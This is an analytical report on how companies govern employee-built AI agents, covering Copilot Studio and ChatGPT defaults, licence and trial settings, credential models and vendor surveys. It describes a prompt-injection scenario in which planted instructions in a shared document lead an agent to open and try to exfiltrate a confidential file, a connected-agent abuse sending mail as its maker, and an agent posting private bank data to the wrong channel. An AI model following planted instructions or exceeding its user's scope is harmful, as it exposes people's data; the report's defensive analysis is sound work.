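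These studies tested individuals, not IT departments, so the 77% can't be used to estimate how many companies keep Microsoft's settings. Defaults should have a weaker effect on IT departments, because they manage settings as part of their job, may follow a security checklist or answer to auditors, and can return to a decision later. But changing a setting in a large organization may require several people's agreement, and employees are likely to complain when a tool stops working, while few will complain about a setting that has always been open.

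### Why vendors leave settings open

Microsoft mainly argues that restrictions discourage people from trying things. Its *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, a November 2026 post, argues that requiring separate approval for every early idea can slow adoption, but concedes that a single shared environment is hard to govern consistently. Microsoft's account of its own IT department also credits the default environment with rapid adoption and experimentation in the early years.

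The argument has some merit. Most early agents are probably small experiments, and an administrator who had to approve each one would soon have a backlog. Employees who had to wait might turn to private accounts, which the company can't see. Microsoft also had a practical reason to leave existing customers' settings alone, because switching off organization-wide sharing in October 2025 would have disrupted companies that relied on it. Microsoft took a similar risk with its Power Apps fix in 2021, but in that case the data was open to the entire internet.

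Vendors also have a commercial interest in open defaults. Microsoft sells the licences and usage that agents depend on, so it benefits when more people build them. It can also charge for the safer arrangement, because users need premium licences to run what they build in the personal environments that routing creates. Microsoft's stated reasons may still be true, but its commercial interest is a reason to want evidence for them.

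The most relevant evidence comes from Microsoft, where makers kept building even after they lost the shared default environment as their starting point. After its IT department introduced personal environments, the creation of new automated workflows rose by 32% month over month, while new activity in the default environment fell to nearly zero. Microsoft, which encourages customers to route makers to personal environments, doesn't separate the effect of routing from other changes at the time, such as growing interest in AI.

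But routing changed only where employees built things. They still didn't need permission, so Microsoft's figures can't show what would happen if building were off until an administrator allowed it. OpenAI took that approach with Enterprise customers. It makes much the same promise of speed as Microsoft, presenting its administrator controls as a way to protect sensitive data while helping teams "move faster with AI".

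## How employees get licences without going through IT

An employee needs a licence before a builder's default settings matter. The human resources coordinator had a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence that the company paid for. Employees without one can start a free trial, buy a licence with their own credit card inside the company's tenant, or pay for a personal subscription and connect it to their work accounts.

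### Features that come with an existing licence

The coordinator's Copilot licence includes Copilot Studio, so the company may have got an agent builder when it only wanted to help staff write emails.

Vendors can also add agents to a product after the customer has bought it. OpenAI did this in November 2026 with Dots, its always-on personal agents. Each dot has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud, works through the apps its user connects, and keeps running between conversations. It effectively becomes a self-built agent once an employee gives it a standing task, such as checking every morning for overdue invoices.

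Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's help pages, describes a two-week preview for administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise. From November 4, employees could use dots only if an administrator enabled them. From November 18, every member of the workspace could create a dot unless an administrator had opted out. OpenAI had launched workspace agents for the same customers with the feature turned off.

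The change didn't create any agents by itself, because employees have to set up their own dots, and each can have only one. But employees can now start work the company pays for. Digital Matters also warns that an employee with two roles gets access if either role allows dots, even if the other turns them off.

Microsoft made a similar change to billing that month. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* that new Copilot licences for companies with up to 300 seats come with usage-based billing turned on from November 2. The subscription covers everyday work, but long-running agent tasks can use credits that Microsoft bills separately. Unless an administrator limits spending, an employee may run up charges without making a purchase.

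### The 2019 dispute over self-service purchase

Microsoft announced in October 2019 that employees would be able to buy three Power Platform products without consulting IT from November 19. The products were Power BI, which turns data into charts and reports, and the app and workflow builders PowerApps and Flow. An employee would need only a work login and a way to pay. Mackie reports in *Microsoft Rethinks Self-Service Purchasing for Power Platform* that Microsoft did not plan to let organizations block these purchases.

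Administrators objected that the plan would undermine purchasing rules, upset budgets and encourage shadow IT. ITPro's *Microsoft U-turns on ‘completely insane’ self-service scheme* describes the comments under Microsoft's announcement as almost all negative. A request for a way to block the purchases collected 6,967 votes, and some respondents wanted purchasing off by default, as before.

On October 31, Microsoft changed the plan in a statement that appears in *The announcement regarding self-service purchase capabilities for Power Platform products* (2019), a thread on its community site. On November 19, the original launch date, administrators would get a way to turn off purchasing for each product. Sales would begin with Power BI on January 14, 2020. One reply in the thread still called the scheme "an underhanded money grab" that would lead uneducated users around corporate spending controls.

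Mackie notes that Microsoft cited customer feedback for both the original plan and the retreat. Both explanations may be true, because the employees who wanted to buy software and the administrators who would have to deal with it are different people.

The administrators got a block but not the default they wanted. The block had no settings page, so they had to use PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool. Microsoft (2024) announced a settings page for autumn 2024, almost five years after the dispute.

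### How the purchase policy works now

An employee can start a purchase from a product's website or from a prompt inside an app. Microsoft's *Self-service purchase FAQ* explains that the employee signs in with a work account, chooses how many subscriptions to buy and pays by credit card. The buyer can then assign licences to colleagues in the same tenant. The buyer is personally responsible for the bill, although many presumably claim it back as an expense. Guests can't buy this way, and neither can employees of government or education customers.

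The AllowSelfServicePurchase policy controls these purchases. It has a separate value for each product, and Microsoft lists 26 of its own products, including Power Apps, Power Automate and Microsoft 365 Copilot. "Enabled" permits purchases and trials, and "Disabled" permits neither. A third value permits only free trials that don't require a card.

An administrator has to disable each product separately, and any product that Microsoft adds later starts as Enabled. Changing a product's setting affects only future purchases and trials. Other companies' software has its own entries in the policy, but the policy doesn't block software subscriptions that employees take out through the Azure portal, Microsoft's website for managing cloud services.

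In 2020, the Microsoft 365 blog EighTwOne showed that disabling self-service purchase for existing products did not disable it for new ones. Its example tenant had disabled purchasing for the Power Platform products when Microsoft announced self-service purchase of Visio and Project, its diagram and planning tools. Microsoft promised that this would not affect existing settings, and the Power Platform products did stay disabled, but Visio and Project were listed as Enabled. According to the blog, administrators couldn't change the default for new products.

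The same gap can let an employee get an agent builder through Copilot. Suppose an administrator at a company with Microsoft's E3 enterprise plan runs a script in August 2024 that disables every product on the list. In October, Microsoft adds a setting for Copilot purchases that is enabled by default. The administrator misses the notice, which Microsoft (2024) published in late September. Nothing happens at first because only employees on Microsoft's plans for smaller businesses can buy Copilot.

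Microsoft then extended the offer to its enterprise plans between late March and late May 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). The option to buy appears inside Copilot Chat, the version of the assistant included in the company's existing subscription. A sales manager there sees it, pays by card and gets a Copilot licence that includes the Copilot Studio plan, though the company had never approved either product for the manager.

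The administrator sees a notification of the purchase and disables Copilot in the policy. No one else can buy it now, but the manager's licence still works. The administrator can take over the licence or ask the manager to cancel it. If the administrator had scheduled the script to run every night, it would probably have disabled Copilot months before the manager could buy it. Setting Copilot to Disabled before the 2025 rollout would also have prevented the purchase, because Microsoft kept existing blocks in place.

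A subscription also stays active after its buyer leaves the company, until the former employee cancels it or an administrator asks Microsoft's customer support to cancel it. If the sales manager had bought licences for five colleagues and then left, the colleagues could keep using them for the rest of the subscription term.

### Why blocking purchases does not block Copilot Studio trials

In January 2024, an administrator noticed an unfamiliar licence called "Microsoft Copilot Studio Viral Trial" in the company's account. "Viral" is Microsoft's term for trials that employees can sign up for themselves. An answer to the administrator's post, *Does anyone know how to disable the Copilot Studio Viral Trial* (Hughes818, 2024), explained how to delete the trial but not how to prevent new ones.

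The relevant setting for these trials is AllowedToSignUpEmailBasedSubscriptions in Entra, Microsoft's service for managing employees' accounts. AllowSelfServicePurchase doesn't cover them. Its list of products includes Microsoft 365 Copilot but not Copilot Studio.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Block Ad-Hoc Email-Based Subscriptions* (2025) describes a test of this setting. The test account's Copilot licence was removed because it would have included Copilot Studio anyway. With the setting off, Entra blocked the account from starting a trial. After the setting was turned back on, the same account could start the trial and open Copilot Studio. This was one test in one tenant, but it isolated the effect of the setting well.

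Microsoft's instructions for blocking trials have been unreliable. The author ran the test because a Microsoft page still told administrators to use a command that Microsoft had retired. A later version of the page, *Block unauthorized self-service agent sign-ups*, told them to set the new parameter to False, which agrees with the test. But the sample script in Microsoft's *Block unauthorized self-service sign-ups and purchases* sets it to true, so an administrator who copied the script to block trials would leave them open.

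The setting also applies to all email-based sign-ups in the company, not just those for Copilot Studio. Microsoft divides Power Platform trials into two types, both allowed by default, and has a separate command that can block either. When mmossel, a user on Microsoft's Power BI forum, asked how to stop Power BI from starting trials automatically, the accepted answer listed four changes.

In July 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot got its own trial that requires no payment card. The 30-day trial is on by default for companies with up to 300 seats, according to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a copy of Microsoft's notice. An administrator can turn it off on the settings page that also controls self-service purchases. Each trial sends the administrator a request for a paid licence, so the administrator learns about the trial only after the employee has started it.

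A small company that wants to decide who gets Copilot Studio has to turn off email-based sign-ups in Entra as well as purchases and trials of Copilot. It also has to consider the Copilot licences it has already handed out.

### Personal subscriptions used for work

These purchase and trial settings don't apply when an employee pays for an agent privately. OpenAI made this cheaper on December 2, 2026, when it opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month; individual users had previously needed a $100 plan. A dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promotes dots for use at home and at work.

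The purchasing clerk could connect a work mailbox to a personal dot and have it chase late deliveries. The employer would see no licence or invoice. Whether the clerk had broken a rule would depend on the employer's policy on personal accounts, if it had one.

An employee usually connects an app by clicking "Allow" on a screen that asks for access to mail, calendars or files. Heaton (2026), who works for a technology consultancy, claims in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* that most Microsoft 365 setups do nothing to prevent this. However, some actions in OpenAI's Outlook, Teams and SharePoint apps need permissions that only an administrator can grant. The employer might still be able to see the connection, since administrators can check which apps have such access.

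Heaton also retells a case from Business Insider in which an agent exposed private data without being attacked. Shane Mac, who runs a software company, had a personal agent with read-only access to his bank accounts. He told it to send a monthly report to a private group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". It instead posted the first report in his company's "Exec-team" Slack channel, where colleagues could see his balance, savings and largest expenses. Mac had connected his work Slack to a different agent, but all his agents shared the same connections.

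Work information can also leak through personal agents. In October 2026, researchers found thousands of shared chats from Muse, Meta's personal agent, in public internet records. Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) reports that the chats included data on employee absences. The coordinator might handle the same kind of data, but in the company's tenant that data would at least be subject to the company's data rules.

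Personal agents seem to have reached workplaces quickly. *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) cites data from Jazz, a security vendor, showing that Muse had touched corporate data at 6% of companies on its launch day and 39% within six weeks. Dots reached 18% in two weeks. Security vendors benefit when the problem looks large, and the companies they can observe aren't a random sample. A company may also count even if only one employee tried the agent.

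Security teams have little information about what these agents can access. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malicious software already on the computer take control of the agent. Meta fixed the flaw within a day, but a company's security staff still had no central view of which accounts and data their colleagues' agents could access, so they couldn't easily tell what an attacker might have reached.

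OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a partial remedy for employers. A ChatGPT Enterprise customer can ask OpenAI support to stop people from connecting accounts on the company's email domain to a personal ChatGPT. The clerk would then get an error when trying to connect the work mailbox to a private dot. The restriction covers 29 apps, including Gmail, Outlook, Slack and SharePoint, but doesn't disconnect any that employees have already linked. It doesn't apply to Muse, and employers without ChatGPT Enterprise can't request it.

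### Whether self-service reveals purchases or sells around IT

Microsoft's best argument for self-service purchase is that employees will buy software anyway. In 2019 it said that IT administrators often "lose visibility and control" when people adopt other companies' products without telling them. When employees buy inside the tenant, administrators can see the buyer, the price and everyone with a licence, the organization owns the data, and its existing access rules still apply. In these respects, a Copilot licence on the sales manager's card is better for the employer than a private dot.

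But this argument applies only to buyers who would otherwise have bought elsewhere, and some would have bought nothing. Microsoft places the offer inside software that employees use every day, so it creates some of the demand that it then makes visible. It said in 2019 that it had received numerous requests for self-service purchase. Those requests are evidence that people wanted to buy, but not that they would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

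The critics are right that self-service purchase bypasses the people who normally control spending. The sales manager's company had disabled it for every product it could, but Microsoft still offered the manager the next one it released. Microsoft could respect the company's choice by adding a switch that also covers future products. It already withholds self-service purchase from all government and education customers, so it should be able to do the same for a whole tenant.

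The administrator's list of purchases shows that the sales manager bought Copilot, but not whether the manager has built an agent or what it can do. Microsoft doesn't expect IT departments to support products that employees buy themselves, but someone still has to review the permissions of anything employees build with them.

Microsoft also offers a button that lets employees request a Copilot licence from their administrator. If a company disables purchases but keeps requests, IT learns who wants the software before anyone pays for it. Handling the requests takes administrators time, and Microsoft presumably loses some sales. The arrangement also works only if administrators respond promptly.

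## Whose permissions an agent uses when other people run it

An agent's maker and the colleagues who use it often have different access rights. A warehouse worker might ask an agent about a customer's payment history without having the right to open that record. The agent can use the worker's rights, the maker's or its own, and whether it returns the record depends on which it uses.

### The help desk agent

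In a February 2026 security post about Copilot Studio, Microsoft describes a hypothetical help desk agent. A member of the support team gives it simple instructions and connects it to a company database through an MCP server to look up customer information in internal tables. That person then turns off sign-in, reasoning that only colleagues will use the agent and that the data belongs to employees.

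The post lists ten common misconfigurations. Microsoft says the help desk agent has "more than half" of them but doesn't specify which. Its description of the agent gives evidence for about four.

| Misconfiguration | Does the help desk agent have it? |
|---|---|
| Shared with the whole organization or broad groups | Yes, in effect, because anyone with the link can use it |
| No sign-in | Yes |
| Risky direct web requests, often in place of connectors | No sign of it |
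| Able to email data to outsiders | No sign of it |
| Unused agents, connections or actions left in place | No sign of it |
| Maker credentials | Very likely |
| Passwords or keys written into the agent | No sign of it |
| MCP tools | Yes |
| No instructions | No, though its instructions are "simple" |
| No active owner (an orphaned agent) | No sign of it |

The total rises to five if simple instructions count as incomplete ones, but "more than half" of ten is at least six.

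It is an inference that the help desk agent uses its maker's credentials. Microsoft warns makers not to turn off sign-in if an agent's tools need the user's credentials, because those tools would stop working. The help desk agent looks up customers without any sign-in, so it must reach the database without the user's credentials. Most likely it uses a connection the maker has signed in to, but it could also use a stored key or a server that doesn't check identity.

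Microsoft says that it repeatedly sees settings like these in real organizations and that security teams rarely get a signal when someone creates such an agent. It gives no count and names no organization that came to harm. It also sells Defender, the security product the post recommends for finding these agents.

### Using the rights of the person who asks

Suppose the maker shares the help desk agent with 5,000 colleagues, 40 of whom can already open the table of customer records. If the agent uses each person's own permissions, which Microsoft calls end-user credentials, nobody else gains access to the table.

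The maker would first have to turn sign-in back on. When a colleague's question requires the database, the agent would prompt them to sign in, unless they already have. According to Microsoft, the action runs under that person's identity and fails if they lack permission for it. The agent would therefore return data from the table only to the 40 people with permission, not to the other 4,960.

The database's log would normally show the name of the colleague who asked, but might not show that the request came through an agent. An investigator who found 300 lookups under one name could struggle to tell whether that colleague had intended all of them or the agent had run some on its own.

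This arrangement stops colleagues from using the maker's rights, but someone who plants instructions in a document may still be able to exploit a user's. Microsoft describes a scenario in which an agent summarizes SharePoint files with the rights of the signed-in user. A dishonest employee hides instructions in a shared document, and the agent follows them and opens a confidential file that the employee couldn't have opened. The agent then tries to email the contents out, but Defender blocks it. Microsoft says its scenarios are "inspired by observed and emerging AI attack techniques" but names no victims, so this one shows a plausible weakness rather than a recorded theft.

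### Using the maker's rights

If the help desk agent uses maker credentials instead, 4,960 of the 5,000 recipients gain access to the customer table. The other 40 already had it.

They gain only the access that the agent's tools provide. A tool that looks up one customer by order number won't return the whole table at once, although a colleague could look up many customers one at a time. If the tool can also change records, then 4,960 more people can change them. If the maker's own access grows, for example after a promotion, the agent's users could also reach any new data that its tools cover.

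The help desk agent needs no sign-in, so anyone with the link can use it, and the maker can't limit it to particular colleagues. Even 5,000 is therefore too low a count of its potential users. Microsoft says that an agent without sign-in "can only access public information and resources," but this seems to contradict its own example, in which such an agent reads internal customer tables.

Maker credentials also make the database's log much less useful, because it would show the maker's name beside every request, including those from the 4,960. To find out who had asked for a particular record, an investigator would have to match the time of the lookup with the agent's conversation history. If the agent doesn't require sign-in, that history may not contain a name either.

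Microsoft recommends maker credentials for low-risk lookups, such as weather forecasts or the phone number of the support team for a given postcode. It recommends the user's credentials for data that only some people are allowed to see, which presumably includes customer records.

Many real cases are less clear. In *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, a question on Microsoft's community site, Duffy (2026) describes an agent that looks things up in ServiceNow, a system for handling support tickets and other requests. Duffy's teammates had no ServiceNow accounts, so they couldn't use the agent when it asked for their credentials. Duffy had read-only access, thought this was enough for the purpose, and switched the agent to maker credentials, which worked.

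This may well have been a sensible decision. Giving the whole team ServiceNow accounts would have taken more work and might have given them more access than they needed. But in effect Duffy decided what the team could see in ServiceNow, and the post doesn't mention anyone checking that decision. In a permissions review, someone would ask whether everyone who can use the agent should see everything it can retrieve with its maker's access.

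### Which default applies where

Microsoft's February post contradicts itself on why an agent might use maker credentials. It says makers may leave them on because they are "the default setting of certain tools", without naming the tools, but it also says Copilot Studio's tools use the end user's credentials by default.

For connectors, the second statement is right. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools* lists the user's credentials as the default, whether a maker adds one tool, a group of tools or a tool inside a scripted conversation. The maker can change this by selecting "Maker-provided credentials" in the tool's details. Automated workflows that an agent runs as tools have the same default. Copilot Studio brings in MCP servers as connectors, so MCP tools probably start with the user's credentials too, although the connector instructions don't discuss them separately. If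 so, the help desk agent's maker must have changed the setting.

Event triggers, by contrast, can use only the maker's credentials, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*. If the help desk agent started whenever a customer's email arrived, nobody would be there to sign in. Every tool it used would also need the maker's credentials, or the agent would stop and wait for a sign-in. Colleagues who chat with the same agent may then be able to use the maker's access too. Copilot Studio shows makers a reminder of this before they publish.

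"Certain tools" may have meant triggers, or the default may have changed shortly before the post appeared. Duffy wrote in early January 2026 that, only a few weeks earlier, Copilot Studio had warned that publishing the agent would use Duffy's own credentials. It then began prompting teammates for theirs. This is one user's account, but it fits a switch in late 2025 that would have made older descriptions of the default out of date.

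Triggers may have changed too. Microsoft announced in *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* that, from June 2, 2025, each user of a shared agent would be able to supply their own credentials for its triggers. But the trigger documentation still describes maker credentials as the only option, so either the feature didn't arrive as announced or Microsoft hasn't updated the documentation.

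Makers can override any of these defaults. Microsoft allows both kinds of credentials in every environment unless an administrator forbids one. The control that blocks maker credentials is off by default, and a notice reposted by itelio gives its general release date as August 25, 2026.

Blocking maker credentials immediately switches all existing agents in the environment to the user's credentials. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail because no user is there to sign in. A company that wants unattended agents therefore has to allow maker credentials or give the agents their own access.

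### Giving the agent its own identity

An agent can also have its own account, and the rights somebody assigns to that account then determine how many people gain access. If the help desk agent's account can read the customer table, 4,960 colleagues gain access to the table through the agent, just as they would with maker credentials. Nobody gains that access if the account can read only a table of delivery dates.

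The advantage is that the agent's account can have far fewer rights than any employee's. A support specialist may need to see payment details, but an agent that answers questions about deliveries doesn't. The database would also log lookups under the agent's name instead of the maker's, though the log still wouldn't show which colleague had asked unless the agent passed that information on.

Microsoft now gives every new Copilot Studio agent an identity in Entra. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that administrators can no longer opt out, and that Microsoft's pages give different start dates for this, May and July 2026. Agents created before May 2026 may still have an older type of identity. Agents made in the simpler Agent Builder don't get an Entra agent identity, according to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*.

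Giving an agent its own identity doesn't change how it signs in to other systems. Microsoft describes the improvement as "governance visibility", which means administrators can find the agent in Entra, see its owner listed as its sponsor and monitor its sign-in activity. Outside Teams, the agent still reaches its connectors through the same connections as before, so a new help desk agent could have its own identity and still read the customer table with its maker's rights.

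Entra would also show only part of what that agent can access. When a maker publishes an agent, Copilot Studio adds permissions to the agent's identity for the standard connectors it uses, and an administrator can look them up. Copilot Studio adds no permissions for MCP servers or custom connectors. The help desk agent reaches its database through an MCP server, so an administrator who reviewed the agent's permissions in Entra would not see the database.

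An agent has its own data access only if someone sets it up. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of this for Dataverse, the database service behind Power Platform. An administrator creates a user account for the agent and assigns it security roles, and audit logs record what it does. In October, Moore (2026) announced a preview of broader agent accounts in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*. According to Microsoft, these accounts let supported agents join Teams and Outlook with limited permissions and appear in the organization chart. Since both kinds of account were announced as previews, most self-built agents presumably still rely on a person's rights.

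Separate identities should make it easier to stop an agent without disrupting anyone's work. If the help desk agent uses its maker's database account, suspending that account also locks out the maker. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that security teams would be able to restrict a risky agent on an employee's computer while the employee keeps their own access. Microsoft is also extending Entra identities to agents from other vendors, including Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, and expects to finish in December. KBY Technologies notes that applying access policies to these identities requires licences that many companies don't have.

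An identity helps only if the system the agent connects to checks it. In *Copilot Studio*, Gomez (2026) describes a conference demonstration in which three agents shared one MCP server with eight tools. Copilot Studio allowed the sales agent to use four of them, the finance agent two and the inventory agent the other two, and these limits held regardless of the model's output.

Gomez then looked in the server's code for the check that enforced the limits and found none. The server required no key or other proof of identity and would answer any request that reached it. Only Copilot Studio enforced the limits, so they didn't apply to anyone who contacted the server directly.

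The weakness was in one custom server, which Gomez had written for a demonstration and whose code he had published, and not in every MCP server. But an employee who builds a quick server for the help desk agent could easily introduce the same weakness. It would not show up in Entra or in the agent's Copilot Studio settings.

### When one agent calls another

More people may be able to use an agent than its maker shared it with. At its 2025 Build conference, Microsoft introduced Connected Agents, a Copilot Studio feature that lets one agent use another's tools and knowledge. A company with one well-tested agent for sending official emails, for example, doesn't need to build the same function into five others.

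Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* found that the feature was turned on by default for new agents, which let other agents in the same environment call them. Calls appeared on the calling agent's activity page but not on the called agent's. Makers also could not see in Copilot Studio which agents had connected to theirs.

Zenity Labs demonstrated the risk with a customer support agent that sent email from its maker's mailbox. A second agent connected to it and used it to send messages that appeared to come from the maker. This was serious because the support agent used the maker's credentials, without which it would have needed the sender's own mailbox.

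In the same article, Zenity presents a product it sells, an inventory of agents that shows these connections, as a remedy. Its test is still specific enough for another Copilot Studio customer to repeat. But Zenity overstates the risk when it advises readers to assume that any agent with the feature on is open to the entire internet, because another agent can connect only under certain conditions.

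Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent* lists the conditions for connecting one agent to another. Both agents must be in the same environment, and the agent being called must be published and allow connections. The maker of the calling agent must also own the other agent or have had it shared with them. Zenity Labs mentions editing rights, while Microsoft refers only to sharing, so it is unclear whether permission to chat with an agent is enough.

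These conditions may offer the help desk agent little protection. If its maker built it in the default environment, it shares that environment with agents from all over the company. If permission to chat is enough, any of the 5,000 recipients who builds agents there could connect one to it. If that second agent is on a public website, strangers might reach the customer table through it without ever seeing the help desk agent's link. Microsoft notes that, depending on how sign-in works, people who use one agent may also need access to the agent it connects to, but the help desk agent has no sign-in.

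Microsoft had not changed the default by spring 2026, when its documentation still stated that any agent can connect to another in the same environment unless the maker turns the setting off. Makers can stop a calling agent from passing on its conversation history, which limits what the second agent receives but not what it can do. The documentation doesn't mention the activity page, so it is unclear whether Microsoft has closed that gap.

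Zenity Labs reports no case of anyone abusing Connected Agents. In the closest recorded incident, Shane Mac's bank report reached the wrong Slack channel through a connection made for a different agent. This happened outside Copilot Studio and did not involve an attack.

Zenity Labs recommends that makers protect an agent by turning off "Let other agents connect to and use this one" before they publish it. The help desk agent's maker would have to know about the setting already, because when Zenity Labs examined the agent's activity page, nothing on it would have given them a reason to look.

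## How common ungoverned agents are

Most large companies have self-built agents, but no reliable figure exists for how many of those agents are ungoverned. Nearly all the published numbers come from companies that sell agent builders or security products. Most of these numbers measure something else, such as whether a company has any agents or how well its managers think they can see them. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed leaders at 27 infrastructure operators and heard of no unapproved agents.

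### Agents that vendors have observed

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents made with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder in November 2025. The figure comes from usage data that Microsoft's services record, so it doesn't depend on self-reporting. An agent is active if it is in production and has interacted with a user or run by itself at least once within 28 days. One active agent is enough for a company to count, so the figure doesn't show how many agents each company has.

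The coordinator's leave agent would count, but so would an agent that the IT department had built, reviewed and listed. Microsoft says IT departments have approved only some of these agents, but it doesn't say how many.

Coding agents have spread quickly too. Netskope (2026), which sells network security, found Claude Code in use at 75% of organizations and Codex at 58%, both up from below 1% a year earlier. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the data cover a subset of Netskope's customers from June 2025 to July 2026. Network traffic doesn't show whether anyone approved the tool, and an organization may be counted even if only a few of its programmers use it.

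An earlier Netskope report found that, in May 2025, 5.5% of organizations had users who built agents with popular programming frameworks and ran them on company premises. That figure covers agents people assembled from code libraries, while the later 75% figure covers use of a finished product, so the difference between them does not measure growth.

Canale and Soulis cite another vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. This is direct evidence that inventories miss some of what programmers install, although MCP servers are not themselves agents.

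### What managers say about agents they cannot see

*Cyber Pulse* also states that 29% of employees have turned to unsanctioned AI agents for work. According to Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents*, this figure comes from a survey that Microsoft commissioned from the research firm Hypothesis Group. The survey questioned more than 1,700 data security professionals rather than employees in general.

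Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), the main report on that survey, describes the respondents as security chiefs and similar decision-makers at companies with at least 500 employees. It omits the 29% figure and the question behind it, but labels similar figures, such as the claim that 58% of employees use personal credentials to access AI for work, as answers from security decision-makers. The 29% is therefore probably an average of managers' estimates about their staff. Employees who use unapproved agents have a reason not to tell those managers.

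Nokod's *The Invisible Enterprise AI Jungle* (2026) reports that security teams see only 44% of the apps, agents and automations that business users create. Nokod, which sells security for software that employees build, surveyed 200 security chiefs. The 44% can only be an estimate, because calculating it would require knowing how many items the teams can't see. It also covers ordinary automated workflows, not just agents.

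The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these, 82% said they had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. Token Security, which sells products for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

In the same survey, 68% of respondents claimed high visibility into their agents, and 82% had found an agent they hadn't known about. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least half gave both answers. The answers are compatible, since a team that searches for agents will find some it didn't know about and may reasonably conclude that its visibility is good. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) nevertheless calls this a mismatch between perception and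 reality. The association's press release also has the headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, although the respondents had reported agents they had already found.

*AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), by Okta, which sells software for managing identities and access, makes a similar argument by comparing executives with office workers. In its survey, 90% of 292 executives were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools, while 52% of 492 office workers had used an AI tool without approval. All of the workers had used AI in the previous three months, so the 52% does not describe office workers in general. The two figures also don't necessarily conflict, because an executive can have a clear view of AI use and know that much of it is unapproved.

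Two more vendor surveys measure different things, so they can't confirm each other, though *Shadow AI's Next Act*, an August 2026 SecureWorld article, treats them as if they do. In one, 51% of 286 decision-makers were not confident that they knew all the agents in their systems. The other, described in ThreatDown's *74% of organizations exposed to shadow AI*, found that 74% of organizations ran more AI tools than they had expected.

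WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether agents are governed. WitnessAI, which sells AI monitoring, commissioned The Harris Poll to survey 300 senior executives at US organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Of those whose organizations were using or piloting agents, 18% (about 38 of 210) said that security had formally inventoried and approved every agent. The other 82% may include companies that had missed one agent and companies that had never made a list.

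| Source | People or systems studied | Period | What it counted | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, telemetry | Fortune 500 companies | Last 28 days of November 2025 | Companies with an active agent from Copilot Studio or Agent Builder | Over 80% | Microsoft, which sells both builders and security for agents |
| Microsoft, survey | 1,725 data security leaders in 10 countries | July–August 2025 | Employees using unapproved agents, according to security leaders | 29% | Microsoft |
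| Netskope | Traffic from a subset of its customers | June 2025–July 2026 | Organizations using Claude Code | 75% | Netskope, which sells network security |
| Nokod | 200 security chiefs | Published April 2026 | Employee-built apps, agents and automations that security teams can see | 44% | Nokod, which sells security for such software |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | High visibility; discovery of an unknown agent; an agent incident in the past year | 68%; 82%; 65% | Token Security, which sells agent security |
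| Okta | 292 executives and 492 office workers in 7 countries | March 2026 | Executives confident in visibility; workers who had used unapproved AI tools | 90%; 52% | Okta, which sells identity management |
| WitnessAI | 300 US executives | May–June 2026 | Organizations using or piloting agents that list and approve all of them | 18% | WitnessAI, which sells AI monitoring |
| *From Frontier to Shadow AI* | 32 people at 27 Australian infrastructure operators | December 2025–April 2026 | Reports of unapproved agents | None | A study by CSIRO, a government agency |

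A few of the surveys relate to the four tests of a governed agent. WitnessAI's 18% figure concerns the inventory. On ownership, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that only 15% of 445 respondents said at least 76% of their agents had a defined owner. Zenity paid for that survey. The results on permissions look better. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the full report on the Token survey, found that 68% of organizations conduct permission reviews, though they may not review every agent.

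The surveys provide little evidence about whether someone can stop an agent. In the Token survey, 11% of respondents said their organization automatically blocks actions outside an agent's scope, but a company without automatic blocking may still have an administrator who can switch the agent off.

Together, these answers suggest that most organizations with agents have at least one that fails a test. They don't show what share of agents fail, which could be 2% in one company and 90% in another.

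### How often agents cause incidents

Survey estimates of how common incidents are vary widely. In the Cloud Security Alliance's Zenity survey, run in September and November 2025, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In its Token survey, run in January 2026, 65% reported agent-related incidents. Incidents may have become more common in those few months, but the difference may also come from the questionnaires, which each sponsor helped to write.

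The figures vary with the definition used. Okta found that 58% of executives reported an AI-related security issue or a close call. In WitnessAI's survey, 86% had investigated at least one AI-related security or operational incident. *Organisations lose sight of employee AI use, report finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 750 leaders in which 88.4% reported a breach involving agents. AvePoint, which sells data governance software, conducted the survey with Osterman Research.

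IBM's 2025 breach study, which Canale and Soulis cite, found a much lower figure. Among organizations that had suffered a breach, one in five reported a breach involving shadow AI. That figure is hard to reconcile with AvePoint's unless the two companies mean quite different things by a breach.

Companies also have to notice an incident before they can report it. A company that monitors its agents closely may report more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its agents are safer.

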